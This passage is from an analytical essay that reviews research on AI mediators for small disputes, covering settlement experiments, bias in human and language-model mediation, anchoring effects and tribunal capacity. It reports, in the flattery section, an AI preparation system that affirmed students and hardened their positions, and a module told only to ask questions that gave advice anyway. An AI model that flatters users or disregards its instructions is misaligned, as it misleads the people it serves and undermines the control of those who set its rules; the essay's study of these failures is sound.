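| Share of openings used to suggest a trade | 38% | | 7% |

The AI group had the fewest impasses, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The results are compatible with an impasse rate anywhere from 25 percentage points lower to 11 points higher with AI mediation than with no mediator. An experiment would need about 800 disputes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true seven-point difference.

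The AI mediator calmed the sellers down. Another model scored the emotion in each seller's messages from 0 to 1, and negative emotion fell from 0.24 just before the AI intervened to 0.18 just after. The human mediators' messages had no significant effect. Angry people tend to cool down a little on their own, so Hale and Gratch also looked at the disputes without a mediator and marked the points where the AI would have intervened. Negative emotion did not fall significantly there either, which makes the AI's effect more convincing.

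The measure is rough. It adds up the model's scores for anger, fear and sadness, which correlated moderately with human readers' ratings for anger (0.58) but hardly at all for sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03). A calmer seller also doesn't necessarily get a better deal.

To judge the quality of settlements, Hale and Gratch compared the two sides' combined points. The AI mediator did better than the human ones in disputes with more room for trades. The advantage was marginally significant (p = .056), meaning that chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong about one time in 18.

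These totals also combine how often people settled with how good their deals were, because every impasse counts as zero points. If every deal were worth 95 points to the two sides together, a group with 47% impasses would average about 50 points per dispute and a group with 58% would average about 40, though the deals were equally good. The AI's advantage in joint gains may therefore partly reflect how often people settled when there was something to trade, so it is weaker evidence that they found better terms.

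### What the design does to the result

Hale and Gratch used an AI buyer because human buyers in this scenario often don't get angry, which leaves a mediator with little to do. The AI buyer made disputes harder to settle. Without a mediator, 54% ended in an impasse, compared with about one in five when two people play the same roles. But a language model then made half of the decisions, and it may respond to a neatly organised proposal from an AI mediator more readily, or less readily, than an angry customer would. The experiment can't show which, so its results apply to one person facing a machine and may not carry over to two people facing each other.

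The human mediators were novices who were paid US$3.50, plus a bonus if the parties agreed. They sent messages nearly as often as the AI, but the AI typically did about three things in each message, such as summing up both positions, asking a question and proposing a trade, while the novices typically did one. Some novices only told both sides that they would have to compromise. A trained mediator would know to do more than that, so the gap between 38% and 7% probably exaggerates the AI's advantage over professionals.

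However, some of the novices' suggestions were good. One novice asked whether the seller would consider a refund if the buyer returned the jersey. Both parties agreed, with the seller offering a full refund. But they then argued about the reviews and who owed whom an apology. The seller said they would no longer negotiate with such customers, and the buyer walked away without a settlement.

The AI's frequent trades may also be largely because the mediators could see both sides' points, since a language model can compare two lists of numbers faster than a person who is also trying to follow an argument. In a real service, the mediator would have to ask people what they want.

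The sellers learned only after the dispute that the buyer, and in some cases the mediator, was an AI. A service that has to disclose at the start that its mediator is an AI might be less effective at calming people.

### Improving a deal after the parties have made it

*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) addresses two of these problems, because both parties were people and the AI had to ask about their interests. In the January 2026 experiment, 344 people negotiated in pairs over the sale price of a web domain. Half the pairs kept whatever deal they made. For the other half, GPT-4.1 then interviewed the buyer and the seller privately and proposed a revised agreement, which replaced the original only if both accepted.

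The negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa proposed the idea in 1985. Before a price is fixed, a buyer who needs the domain urgently hides this, because the seller would charge more. Once the price is fixed, telling the mediator about the deadline is much less risky, because the original deal stands if either side rejects a revised one. The buyer may then discover that the seller also wants to finish quickly.

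In Yang and Nyarko's study, both sides accepted the AI's version in 65 of 75 pairs. An earlier system calculated better deals from preferences that people had entered before the talks. In a study of that system, only 21 of 163 pairs with room for improvement improved their deal. Its users had to reopen the bargaining themselves, whereas Yang and Nyarko's participants had a short conversation and pressed a button.

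People who had the AI's help rated their satisfaction with the agreement at 5.64 out of 7, against 4.90 for those who didn't. They gave these ratings immediately afterwards. The comparison group had no interview, so some of the gain may come from the attention of being interviewed. Participants could also copy their private interests from their role instructions and paste them into the interview. People in real disputes have no such instructions, and may not know what they want until somebody asks the right question.

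The AI left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 pairs. It added other terms that people had usually left out, mostly on payment dates and who would handle the transfer. That helps in a small dispute, where a vague promise to pay can easily cause the next argument. But the AI improves a deal without questioning it. The tenant with broken heating had agreed to pay $2,400. If an AI mediator interviewed her afterward, it might move the due date to her payday and add a promise of a good reference, which would probably make her more satisfied but leave her paying too much.

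### Flattery

Bergen and Kraus suspect that flattery explains why students who prepared for mediation with their AI system ended up firmer in their positions than students who prepared with professionals. Other results fit this pattern. Students who used the AI felt significantly better prepared to stay true to their principles but did not gain significantly in confidence as negotiators, and the reverse was true of students who worked with professionals. Both groups became more confident of a good outcome for everyone, so a service that asked users only about that would have missed the difference.

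A flattering mediator can reduce the number of settlements even if nobody behaves badly. In a simple model of blind bidding, where each side's limit is equally likely to fall anywhere from $0 to $1,000, a deal is possible in half of all disputes. Suppose preparation with an AI makes each claimant hold out for $50 more and each payer offer $50 less. A deal is then possible only if the payer's original limit was at least $100 above the claimant's, which happens in 40.5% of disputes, almost a fifth fewer than before.

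Bergen and Kraus then tried to remove the flattery. They told the system to challenge vague answers, to ask what would happen if the roommate saw things completely differently, and to make users consider how likely their plan was to work. They also made the module that checks each message stricter, and it intervened in 22.2% of messages, up from 2.6%. With another 22 students, the share of messages that affirmed the student fell from 36.6% to 16.8%, slightly below the professionals' rate.

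Students gained confidence as negotiators with the new version, but their trust in the mediator no longer rose significantly. It rose by 0.41 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.67 for the flattering version. With so few students, the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, companies that judge their mediators by user ratings have a problem, because a version meant to make people more flexible would score worse than one that tells them they are right. Bergen and Kraus don't report whether students who used the new version still came out firmer in their positions, which was the reason for changing it.

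Firmness is sometimes justified. The tenant had a good defence and should have been firmer. A quarrel over chores has no legal answer, so this experiment can't show whether people held out because a machine flattered them or because they were right. A mediator for real disputes would need to know enough law to encourage people with a strong case and challenge people without one.

People can also come to mediation overconfident because a chatbot has flattered them about their claims. In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, lawyers complain that clients who use AI get unrealistic expectations, which makes cases harder to settle. Lawyers have their own reasons to dislike clients who check their advice, so their complaints are weak evidence of how often this happens. But if both parties arrive after long talks with chatbots that agreed with them, an AI mediator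 may first have to correct their expectations.

### Predicting the settlement figure

An AI could also act as an evaluative mediator by estimating what a case is worth. In *AI can now resolve commercial disputes. Is the world ready?* (Wolters Kluwer, May 2025), a mediator described testing this on 12 anonymised disputes. He wrote prompts that took a language model through the documents of each dispute, the possible results of a trial and the probability of each result. The model then calculated an average and suggested a settlement. In all 12 disputes, its figure was within 10% of the real settlement.

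A simple case shows how precise that is. Suppose a claim for $4,000 has a 50% chance of succeeding in full, a 20% chance of winning half and a 30% chance of failing. Its average value is

0.5 × $4,000 + 0.2 × $2,000 = $2,400

If the model is 6 points too optimistic, putting the chance of full success at 56% and of failure at 24%, the figure rises to $2,640, which is 10% too high. To match 12 settlements this closely, the model had to judge the parties' prospects about that precisely each time, and the parties had to settle near the average value of the case.

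The model may be that good, but there are other possible explanations. The mediator got this result after refining his prompts, and if he refined them on the same 12 disputes, he was partly fitting them to the answers. Documents prepared for a mediation can also include earlier offers, which would greatly narrow the range of likely settlements. The sample is also small, since a model that came within 10% in only 78% of cases would still get 12 out of 12 about one time in 20. The mediator was also building a service on the method, so he had an interest in the result. A convincing test would fix the prompts first, remove all offers from the documents and use new cases.

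A model can predict settlements accurately and still suggest unfair figures. As Fiss argued, the cost of a hearing lowers what a claimant will accept, so a model that predicts settlements well will suggest offers that reflect that cost. If most tenants with broken heating agree to pay in full because nobody tells them about the rent reduction, a model trained on their settlements will suggest that the next tenant pay the full $2,400.

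Comparing the model's figures with tribunal decisions would be a better test of fairness. Decided cases are not typical of all disputes, since the parties failed to settle them, but the decisions at least apply the law.

The mediator also doubted that people would accept a figure from an AI, however good it was. After a long day of negotiation, people come to believe that the current offer is the best they will get, but a number on a screen doesn't have that process behind it. He planned to build confidence by showing the parties a short summary and then a fuller analysis before the figure. This would probably help, but it would also make a bad figure more persuasive.

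### What no one has measured in real disputes

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned real disputes to an AI mediator and tracked the results. The most likely source of field data is Dyspute.ai. Its founder, Renee Jackson, says in LawNext's *Dyspute.ai Launches Adri v2, a 24/7 Asynchronous AI Mediation Platform* (2026) that its AI mediator, Adri, is best suited to two-party disputes under US$25,000. Mediation Magazine's *MedAItion* reports that her pilots with mediation providers were only beginning to produce real cases, and that she hoped to have a meaningful number by autumn. She expects courts to refuse to be "the guinea pigs", so she wants to show that the platform works at least as well as a human mediator before she approaches them.

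If providers choose which cases to send to Adri, they would probably choose the easy ones, so even a high settlement rate from these pilots would be hard to interpret.

The longer-term results matter more, but none of the experiments could measure them because the participants were acting. In the jersey dispute, for example, nobody had to pay a refund a month later. People are likely to break a quick agreement that skips an awkward question. Suppose an AI mediator settles 60 of every 100 disputes and the parties keep half of those agreements, while a human mediator settles 45 and the parties keep 80%. The AI settles more disputes, but only 30 of its agreements last, compared with 36 of the human's.

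A tenant who is relieved on the day she settles may also come to regret it after a neighbour tells her about the rent reduction. A survey three months later could give people a page of information about their rights and then ask whether they would sign the same agreement again. A court could check its records at almost no cost to see whether the same two parties had come back. To test the terms, a tribunal member who had not seen the settlement could read the file and write down what they would have ordered.

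A court testing an AI mediator would need about 1,560 disputes in each group of the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the settlement rate from 50% to 55%. Detecting a rise from 50% to 75% would take only about 55 disputes in each group, and a court as busy as West Valley City's would register that many in under three months.

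## Does the weaker party do worse?

An AI mediator could settle more cases than a human one while landlords did better and tenants did worse. A court would notice this only if it compared what each kind of party received. There are no trials of AI mediators in real disputes, so the evidence comes from human mediators, one online court system and tests of language models.

A party can be weaker because they have less money, experience or legal help, or because they belong to a group that faces discrimination. Informal procedures could worsen either disadvantage, for different reasons.

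### Why informality might hurt

Marc Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) sorts parties by how often they litigate. One-shotters, such as a spouse in a divorce, rarely litigate, and their claims are often too large for them to handle calmly or too small to be worth pursuing. Repeat players, such as insurers and finance companies, have many similar cases, little at stake in any one of them, and enough money to plan for the long run.

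Repeat players write the contract and set the deposit before any dispute begins. They employ specialists, and they can settle the cases likely to set a precedent against them while fighting the rest. They also get to know court staff. Galanter quotes an observer of wage deduction cases who thought the clerk was more receptive to creditors' accounts because he knew them but not the debtors.

An AI mediator might give creditors a new advantage, even though it would not get friendly with them. A company with 10,000 cases can vary its opening offer, record how the mediator responds and keep using whichever offer works best, while a tenant gets only one attempt.

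Cheap procedures can also remove an advantage that small claimants now have. Galanter cites research finding that insurers overpaid small injury claims, partly because fighting them cost too much. If a claim is worth $300 on average and defending it costs $200, an insurer saves money by settling for anything under $500. If software cuts the cost of defending it to $20, the limit falls to $320. Automation therefore helps small claimants only if it saves them more than it saves the other side.

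According to *The Two Motifs of Why the Haves Come Out Ahead*, a large body of research confirms that repeat players do better. Much of it compares organisations with individuals, which only roughly matches Galanter's distinction between repeat players and one-shotters.

Delgado, Dunn and colleagues argued in *Fairness and Formality* (1985) that a court's rules and its expectation of fairness restrain people from acting on their prejudices. Informal procedures lack these restraints, so disempowered people run a greater risk of prejudice there. LaFree and Rack, in *The Effects of Participants' Ethnicity and Gender on Monetary Outcomes*, cite a 1972 experiment that supports the idea. Law students received a list of lawful and unlawful considerations for a test case, and even those who admitted a bias gave less weight to the unlawful ones. An AI mediator could use a similar list, so online mediation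 need not be informal in the way that worried Delgado and colleagues.

Grillo (1991) argued in *The Mediation Alternative* that compulsory mediation can be dangerous for women, especially in custody disputes. She objected that mediators discourage blame and anger and steer parents towards the future, which can silence a mother who has good reason to be angry. Her objection applies to current AI tools. LLMediator softened a tenant's ultimatum into a gentle reminder, and Hale and Gratch counted lower negative emotion as a success for their AI mediator.

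### Judges and mediators in Albuquerque

LaFree and Rack tested these fears in the small claims court of Albuquerque, New Mexico, in 1990 and 1991. They randomly selected newly answered claims for mediation. Volunteers with at least 40 hours' training mediated in pairs, and the mediation centre told them not to give opinions on settlements or likely court outcomes. LaFree and Rack compared the amount each claimant won, as a share of the amount claimed, in 153 mediated cases and 306 cases decided by a judge. Minority here mostly means Hispanic, and Anglo means non-Hispanic white.

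| | Share claimants won, judge | Share claimants won, mediation | Share respondents paid, judge | Share respondents paid, mediation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo men | 74% | 71% | 57% | 62% |
| Anglo women | 60% | 69% | 68% | 49% |
| Minority women | 65% | 46% | 75% | 65% |
| Minority men | 55% | 40% | 69% | 66% |

In mediation, minority men with a claim of US$1,000 received an average of US$398, compared with US$712 for Anglo men. Anglo women did at least as well in mediation as in court, whether they were claimants or respondents, which doesn't fit the fear that women in general settle for less. LaFree and Rack warn that the results might be different in divorce and custody cases.

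Part of the gap came from the kinds of cases people brought. Anglo men were more likely to be collecting debts or to have a lawyer, and such claimants tend to win a larger share. After LaFree and Rack controlled for nine features of each case, court outcomes showed no statistically significant difference by ethnicity or gender. In mediation, minority men still received 20 percentage points less than Anglo men. Minority women received 15 points less, but that difference was not quite statistically significant.

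This is weaker evidence against mediation than it looks, because minority men also did worse than Anglo men in court, by an estimated 8 points. The 12-point difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about 10 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The study is good evidence that minority men did worse than Anglo men in mediation, but much weaker evidence that a judge would have treated them better.

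Mediation also reduced one advantage of repeat players. Having a lawyer raised a claimant's share by 28 points in court but by only 4 points in mediation, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Debt collectors had an advantage of more than 20 points in both settings.

The mediators' ethnicity seemed to matter. With two Anglo mediators, Anglo claimants received 72% of their claims and minority claimants 37%. With two minority mediators, the figures were 61% and 50%. Only 16 minority claimants had two minority mediators, and the gap narrowed partly because Anglo claimants got less.

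LaFree and Rack thought that respondents conceded less to minority claimants, that Anglo mediators more often assumed an Anglo claimant's demand for money was not negotiable, and that minority claimants were more willing to accept something other than money. In one vandalism case, a Hispanic man had witnesses and his Anglo neighbours had confessed to most of the damage. But the two Anglo mediators described him as "rigid and authoritarian" and turned to helping the neighbours clarify what they wanted.

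Accepting something other than money isn't always a loss. Minority claimants were more satisfied with non-monetary settlements, which the comparison of money outcomes leaves out, than with cash ones. One woman accepted a non-monetary settlement for a damaged silver belt buckle. She was unhappy about it and uncomfortable confronting the man who had damaged it, yet she reported being "very satisfied" with the outcome.

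The study's most worrying result comes from ten cases in which both mediators were women and the claimant was a minority woman. All ten ended in agreement, nine of them during the session. In the six cases where LaFree and Rack could measure the outcome in money, the claimants received an average of 6% of what they had claimed. Six cases are too few to show much about women mediators, but a programme that counted only settlements would have recorded all six as successes.

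All this happened in one county more than 30 years ago. Later studies of informal dispute resolution have given conflicting results, often from small samples, so nobody knows how widely the pattern holds.

### Hiding who people are

Supporters of online dispute resolution argue that software could remove much of this bias. In a written exchange, the mediator can't see a face or hear an accent, and the same program handles every case.

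The best evidence on this question is *Are Litigation Outcome Disparities Inevitable* (Mentovich, Prescott and Rabinovich-Einy, 2020), which compares face-to-face and online proceedings for civil infractions, a category of minor offences, in two Michigan courts. Outcomes in face-to-face proceedings varied with people's age and race but not gender. The differences by age and race faded online. The article discloses that Prescott co-founded the company that makes the software and owns part of it.

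The result may not carry over to mediation. In Michigan the decision-maker was an official and the other side was the state, so hiding a person's identity from the court hid it from everyone who could affect the outcome. Neighbours in a dispute already know who the other is. If respondents offer less to minority claimants, as they did in Albuquerque, a mediator who can't see either party will pass on the lower offers.

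Besides changing what the court could see, the online system gave the process more structure and left less to officials' discretion, and Mentovich and colleagues can't fully separate these effects. They also warn that written exchanges may introduce different biases. For example, spelling and vocabulary can reveal a good deal about someone's schooling, and a party whose second language is English may seem less credible.

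*An experiment on algorithmic mediation* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026) describes a trial that tests how seeing cues to the other person's gender affects bargaining. The researchers plan for 480 people to play ten rounds each for points that affect their pay. Half bargain through an algorithm with fixed rules, and half exchange offers freely. In each half, some people see the gender cues and some don't. The researchers measure how much people demand above their private fallback, whether they agree, and whether the results stay fair when two people swap fallbacks. The trial runs until 31 March 2027.

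The trial should show whether seeing the other person's gender changes what people demand, and the team calculates an 87% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations. Whether the algorithm narrows the gap between men and women is harder to test. Among people who can see gender, the test compares four groups of only 60, and the gap would have to change by about 0.7 standard deviations for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A null result could therefore miss a fairly large benefit. The trial also can't show whether a language model is biased, because its mediator only applies rules to numbers.

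### The same facts under different names

In *Gender Bias in LLMs*, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) asked four language models to divide parenting time after a divorce under Czech law. One version of the story called the parents Adam and Eve, and the other called them Parent1 and Parent2. The team gave one parent one of nine problems, such as heavy drinking, violence towards the other parent, or moving the children to Prague without consent. They ran each combination 20 times and got 2,494 usable answers.

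The neutral version is essential because the second parent had also taken parental leave and earned less, so a model might favour that parent for reasons unrelated to the name. The table shows how much more time the second parent received than the first when each had the same problem, averaged over all nine.

| Model | Gap between Eve and Adam | Gap between Parent2 and Parent1 | Effect of the names |
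|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 4 points | −1 point | 5 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 points | 3 points | 15 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 points | 3 points | 5 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 3 points | 3 points | 0 points |

Three of the models, but not Llama, favoured the mother because of the names. The largest effect may be partly a recording error. When the violent parent was Eve, Claude gave her 68% of the time on average, compared with 30% for Parent2. If Claude had given Eve 32%, the other parent would have received 68%, so much of the apparent bias would disappear if some runs recorded the wrong parent's share. This is hard to check because Harašta and colleagues generally didn't keep the models' full answers. They call the results preliminary and have not yet tested them for statistical significance.

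The results also undermine the claim that software treats like cases alike. When Adam had moved the children, Gemini gave him an average of 33% of the time with them, with a standard deviation of 19 points, so two fathers with identical facts could easily be told 15% and 50%. A service could reduce this variation by averaging many runs, but a parent who asks a chatbot once gets a single answer. Two parents who each ask before mediation may therefore arrive with incompatible expectations, even if the model is unbiased.

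### How a proposed figure becomes an anchor

A biased figure does more harm when people adjust their own views towards it, an effect called anchoring that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. Anchoring probably affects people who are rarely in disputes more, because a landlord with 500 flats can compare the figure with past cases and a tenant usually can't.

Suppose the tenant's claim for her $600 deposit is worth $360 on average. She is unsure of this and would accept $300, while the landlord would pay up to $360. When the mediator proposes a figure, the tenant moves her limit halfway towards it, and the landlord moves a tenth of the way.

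| Mediator's figure | Tenant would accept | Landlord would pay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300 | $360 | Settlement around $330 |
| $200 | $250 | $344 | Settlement around $297 |
| $500 | $400 | $374 | No deal |

A figure that is much too low costs the tenant about $33 and still produces a settlement, while one that is much too high produces an impasse because she now expects more than the landlord will pay. A company that judged its mediator by settlement rate would count the low figure as a success and the high one as a failure, and would gradually adjust the system against tenants without anyone intending to.

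The simplest protection is to ask both parties for their own figure and reasons before showing them any figure. A service could also show what tribunals usually award instead of what other people have settled for.

### Learning from old settlements

Settlement records reflect any inequality that shaped the settlements. A model trained on the Albuquerque mediations to predict settlements would predict about US$701 on a US$1,000 claim by an Anglo claimant and US$424 on the same claim by a minority claimant. Removing ethnicity from the data would help only partly. Minority claimants in mediation were more likely to sue as individuals and less likely to have a lawyer, so a model could still predict lower figures for them from those details.

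How long the inequality lasts depends on what else changes. Suppose a new service explains people's rights so well that minority claimants would now settle for US$701 on their own, but its model still proposes the old US$424. If people end up halfway between the two, they settle for about US$563. A model retrained on those settlements proposes US$563, so people then settle for US$632, and for US$666 after another round. The inequality shrinks, but claimants in all three rounds still get less than US$701. If nobody explains their rights, the figure stays at US$424, and nobody can tell from the data alone that it is wrong.

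Czech custody decisions show how quickly such records go out of date. Harašta and colleagues report that courts gave mothers sole custody in 86.6% of cases in 2012 and 64.5% in 2024. If the share fell steadily, a model trained on equal numbers of cases from each year would estimate it at about 76%, 11 points above the 2024 figure.

### When each side brings its own AI

Parties increasingly have their own AI, and one side's will sometimes be better than the other's. Harašta and colleagues describe a two-tier market in which most people use general chatbots while a few can afford specialised legal models with safeguards and consistency checks.

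The gap might persist because Galanter's economies of scale also apply to software. Suppose a deposit dispute could settle anywhere from $300 to $400. Two equally good agents would settle at $350, but a better agent on the landlord's side would bring that down to $330. The tenant loses $20, so she has no reason to pay more than that for a better agent of her own. A company with 10,000 such disputes a year gains $200,000, so it can spend most of that on its agent and still come out ahead.

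Still, having a mediocre agent instead of a good one may be a smaller disadvantage than having no lawyer, and most people sued over a debt today have none. A free chatbot that tells a tenant about her rent reduction could be worth far more to her than the $20 she loses to a better negotiator.

Weak agents can also fail in ways that cost much more than $20. Bergen and Kraus instructed a module to only ask questions, but it gave advice anyway. If a tenant's agent revealed the minimum she would accept despite instructions to keep it secret, the landlord could offer exactly that amount. Giving only one side an AI may also make agreement harder, as it seems to have done in the jersey dispute.

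The stronger party can also submit more evidence. Harašta and colleagues cite research suggesting that the amount and order of evidence can sway language models. A company's agent can produce 40 pages of orderly documents in a minute, while the tenant has only a photograph of a carpet. A length limit, like the Civil Resolution Tribunal's 20,000 characters per claim, would reduce this advantage without restricting most individuals.

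A mediation service could offer both parties the same agent. It could also measure how much unequal agents matter by running invented disputes twice, with the agents swapped the second time. If a tenant's settlement rose by $20 when she had the landlord's agent, the service could tell people how much a better agent was worth before they started bargaining.

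## Does automation let a service handle more disputes?

Checking settlements for bias and phoning people who seem frightened take staff time, and most public services are already short of it. Sceptics argue that the mediation conversation rarely limits how many disputes a service can handle. A service also needs staff to screen claims, money to pay those staff, respondents who take part and a way to make the loser pay. If any of these is scarce, an AI mediator only makes disputes reach that bottleneck sooner.

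No court or tribunal seems to have run an AI mediator on a large scale, so the evidence comes from services that automated other steps or hired more human mediators.

### The queue in British Columbia

The Civil Resolution Tribunal has been online since it opened, so its accounts show whether a digital service handles more disputes per employee as it grows. In the year to March 2025 it received 8,806 claims of all kinds and closed 6,928. Open disputes rose by 30% to 8,044. The average time to resolve a dispute rose from 150 days in 2022/23 to 208 in 2023/24 and 277 in 2024/25. The tribunal blames rising volumes and a budget that the provincial government sets.

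| | 2021/22 | 2024/25 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New disputes | 5,309 | 8,806 | +66% |
| Disputes closed | 5,163 | 6,928 | +34% |
| Staff and tribunal members at year end | 82 | 112 | +37% |
| Disputes closed per person | 63 | 62 | −2% |
| Direct cost per dispute, such as salaries | $1,194 | $1,287 | +8% |
| Overhead per dispute | $970 | $822 | −15% |
| Total cost per dispute | $2,164 | $2,109 | −3% |

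The tribunal closed a third more disputes with about a third more staff. Staffing was often lower during 2024/25 than at year-end, so output per person probably rose a little. Overhead per dispute, which includes software licences, fell because it was spread over more disputes. Direct costs went up, partly because of pay rises. Although the tribunal does nearly everything online, salaries and benefits made up 83% of all spending.

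The tribunal's fees cover about 4% of its spending. A claimant with a $600 claim pays $125, while the average dispute costs the tribunal $2,109. Small claims generally cost less than that average, though the tribunal can't say how much less. The service is cheap to use mainly because taxpayers fund it, and each extra claim raises the tribunal's costs while adding little to its budget.

Online filing may have created the queue by making it easy to start a claim without helping people finish one. Small claims applications rose by 37% in three years, while closures rose by only 19%. In one month in mid-2026, the Civil Resolution Tribunal closed 548 small claims, of which only 22 ended in a recorded agreement. Another 6,735 were still open, which would take about a year to close at that rate.

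Many people withdraw their claim once they reach a deal, so the figure of 22 leaves out some settlements. Much of the growth had nothing to do with easy filing. Of the 991 additional claims in 2024/25, 507 were motor vehicle injury claims about accidents before May 2021, under rules that have since changed. Small claims rose by 4% that year. A tribunal that took paper forms would probably have built up a backlog on the same budget.

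Supporters of AI mediation can argue that the same queue is the best place to use it. People wait months for a case manager to contact them, and the negotiation page they could use in the meantime offers no guidance. An AI mediator could work there without taking staff time, and a dispute that didn't settle would keep its place in the queue.

The tribunal's staffing gives a rough idea of how much this could help. In March 2025 it had 18 tribunal members, 14 people supporting their decisions, 25 case managers and 38 people on information and intake. The other 17 were managers, lawyers and administrators. Suppose an AI mediator took over everything the case managers do, and those 25 people moved to other stages. Then 95 people would share the work that 70 do now, and the tribunal could close

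6,928 × 95 / 70 ≈ 9,400 disputes a year

That is about 600 more than it received. An average wait of 150 days corresponds to roughly 3,600 open disputes (8,806 × 150 / 365). If the queue shrank by 600 a year, the tribunal would need more than seven years to reach that level.

If the AI mediator also settled half of the disputes that now need a final decision, it would free about 16 of the 32 people who make or support decisions. The tribunal could then close about 12,200 disputes a year and reach the shorter queue in about 16 months. This estimate is optimistic, because tribunal members also issue default decisions and nobody has shown that an AI mediator can settle so many disputes that people could not settle. But it suggests that replacing case managers would add much less capacity than settling disputes that now go to a tribunal member.

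Courts can also require a tribunal to spend more time on a case. In 2024 the Supreme Court of British Columbia set aside a CRT decision about property alterations. The key issue was whether the owners' council had approved the work, and the court held that the tribunal had not properly considered whether it needed a fuller procedure, such as an oral hearing, to find out. The court said this duty is especially important when people represent themselves, as most small claimants do. Applications for court review of CRT decisions rose from 23 to 33 that year.

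### England's telephone mediators

England has expanded mediation by hiring more mediators, without automating their work. HM Courts & Tribunals Service (HMCTS), which runs the courts of England and Wales, gives parties to most defended small claims a free one-hour mediation appointment by phone. The parties don't speak to each other, so the mediator carries messages between them, a task that software could plausibly take over. To prepare for compulsory mediation, HMCTS recruited 39 mediators (HMCTS, *Preparing for the requirement to mediate in small claims*, 2024), which raised the total from 25 to 64 (New Law Journal, *Mediation compulsory for (almost) all*, 2024).

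Before mediation became compulsory, 52.5% of mediated cases settled, but only 19% of parties used the service, according to the Ministry of Justice. An earlier opt-out trial had brought in only slightly more cases, HMCTS reported. Compulsion brought in far more. A minister's parliamentary answer, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Mediation* (2026), gives 81,206 referrals between August 2024 and August 2025, of which 56,268 led to a mediation and 19,536 settled.

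The service held over 69,000 sessions in the year to March 2026, and 30% led to a settlement, according to HMCTS's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026). That is at least a fifth more sessions than in the minister's figures for an overlapping period, but only about 6% more settlements.

Making mediation compulsory still achieved much of what the government wanted. When mediation was voluntary, about 10% of eligible cases settled through it (19% × 52.5%), compared with 24% of referred cases in the first year of the expanded scheme. But mediators now hold more than three sessions per settlement, up from fewer than two, because they spend more of their time with people who don't want a deal. Legal Futures' *MoJ rules out any exemptions to small claims mediation plan* explains that parties meet the obligation just by attending. The best argument for automation is that a failed session with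 an AI mediator would cost almost nothing, so a low success rate would be acceptable.

The rate may also improve over time. In Scotland, uptake and settlement have been low for the first year or two wherever mediation was introduced, according to the University of Strathclyde's *Mediation in Civil Cases*. So far, though, England's rate has fallen.

The service is also getting slower. In 2024 it aimed to hold appointments within 28 days of a referral, according to Legal Futures' *Compulsory small claims mediation to go live next month*. Fuller, Allchorne and colleagues (2026), lawyers at DAC Beachcroft, report in *Compulsory small claims mediation update* that by April 2026 most dates were six to eight weeks away and the wait was growing. When fault isn't disputed, their vehicle hire and damage team settles about 25% of its mediated cases during the call. They also report that experienced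 mediators now ask at the start whether a deal is possible and end the call quickly if it isn't. If the service still has 64 mediators, each handles more than 1,000 sessions a year, or about five per working day.

Mediation was also meant to save judges' time. The government predicted that it would reduce small claims hearings by 15% to 55% and free 1,400 to 5,200 days of court time a year. A 30% reduction would free about 2,800 days, which is under 4% of the 75,000 days the civil courts sat in 2025-26. The real saving is probably smaller, because many small claims settle without a mediator.

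Waiting times don't show a clear benefit either. In early 2026 the median small claim took 37.6 weeks to reach trial, over five weeks less than a year earlier, according to Legal Futures' *County court delays continue to fall, figures show*. But waits for larger claims, which the scheme does not cover, fell by nearly 11 weeks, so something other than compulsory mediation was probably reducing delays. In the next quarter the median for small claims was 41 weeks, slightly longer than a year earlier, Legal Futures reported.

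A separate English pilot tested whether judges save time by deciding small claims on paper. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee's *Small Claims Determination on Paper* (2026) reports that these decisions took an average of 53 minutes, against 44 for hearings in person. Courts adjourned 8% of the paper cases, compared with 20% of hearings, so the total time was probably about the same. The paper average covers only 100 cases, and the committee warns that courts record times unreliably. Judges had to write reasons for each paper decision, which may be why they saved so little time. Tribunals may therefore not work faster just because the parties no longer meet.

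Automation has helped with clerical work. A tool that HMCTS introduced in its national centre for civil claims in June 2025 has processed more than 1.4 million tasks and now sorts at least 70% of emails automatically. But automation can also spread errors quickly. In September 2025 a fault in the online claims service added the full court fee to some judgments against people even though the court had reduced or waived the fee. The fault affected fewer than 5% of the service's judgments, but staff had to review and correct them.

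### How many disputes one mediator can handle

Alex Sanchez, who ran the online programme at Franklin County Municipal Court in Columbus, Ohio, said in 2020 that he was mediating 23 disputes at once, while in person he could do only one an hour, according to Big If True's *Some courts are using this online tool to end debt collection cases*. The first figure is a number of simultaneous cases and the second is an hourly rate, so the comparison doesn't show that he was 23 times as productive online.

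The number of cases a mediator has open at once is different from the number they finish each week. A mediator who does one case an hour for 35 hours a week finishes 35 a week. A mediator with 23 cases open at once matches that only if each case lasts about three working days. If people reply in the evenings and a case takes two weeks, that mediator finishes 11 or 12 a week.

Taking two weeks doesn't make online mediation less efficient, because the mediator is free for most of that time. The number of cases a mediator can handle depends on how many minutes of attention each one needs. At 20 minutes per case, one mediator could finish 105 a week and would have 210 open at any time. An AI that drafted messages and summarised the conversation might well get a case down to 20 minutes, and an AI mediator that ran the conversation itself would need even less of a person's time.

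Sanchez's court had far fewer cases than that. The programme had about 1,500 users in roughly its first four years, or about 375 a year. Even if each user had a separate case, one mediator could have handled a year's cases in person in 11 weeks. The platform was good value, since it cost less than US$10,000 a year and the court resolved 75% to 80% of users' cases. But few defendants filed an answer, and the court could not refer a case to mediation without one, so more capacity would have made little difference.

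New Mexico had the same problem on a larger scale. In the nine months to February 2020, its courts opened at least 13,800 debt cases and referred 949 to online negotiation. Creditors made the first offer in only 21% of those, about 200 cases. Thirty-four defendants responded, and 22 cases ended in agreement. Most defendants who responded seem to have reached a deal, so a better mediator could have added at most about a dozen agreements.

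### Two platforms that closed

A service can also fail because too few people use it to justify its cost. The Dutch Rechtwijzer, which began in 2007, grew into a platform for divorcing couples. Each partner answered questions about their needs, then the couple worked through model solutions together. They could ask for a mediator or a binding decision, and a legal professional checked every agreement for fairness. This careful design answered many of the objections to automated mediation.

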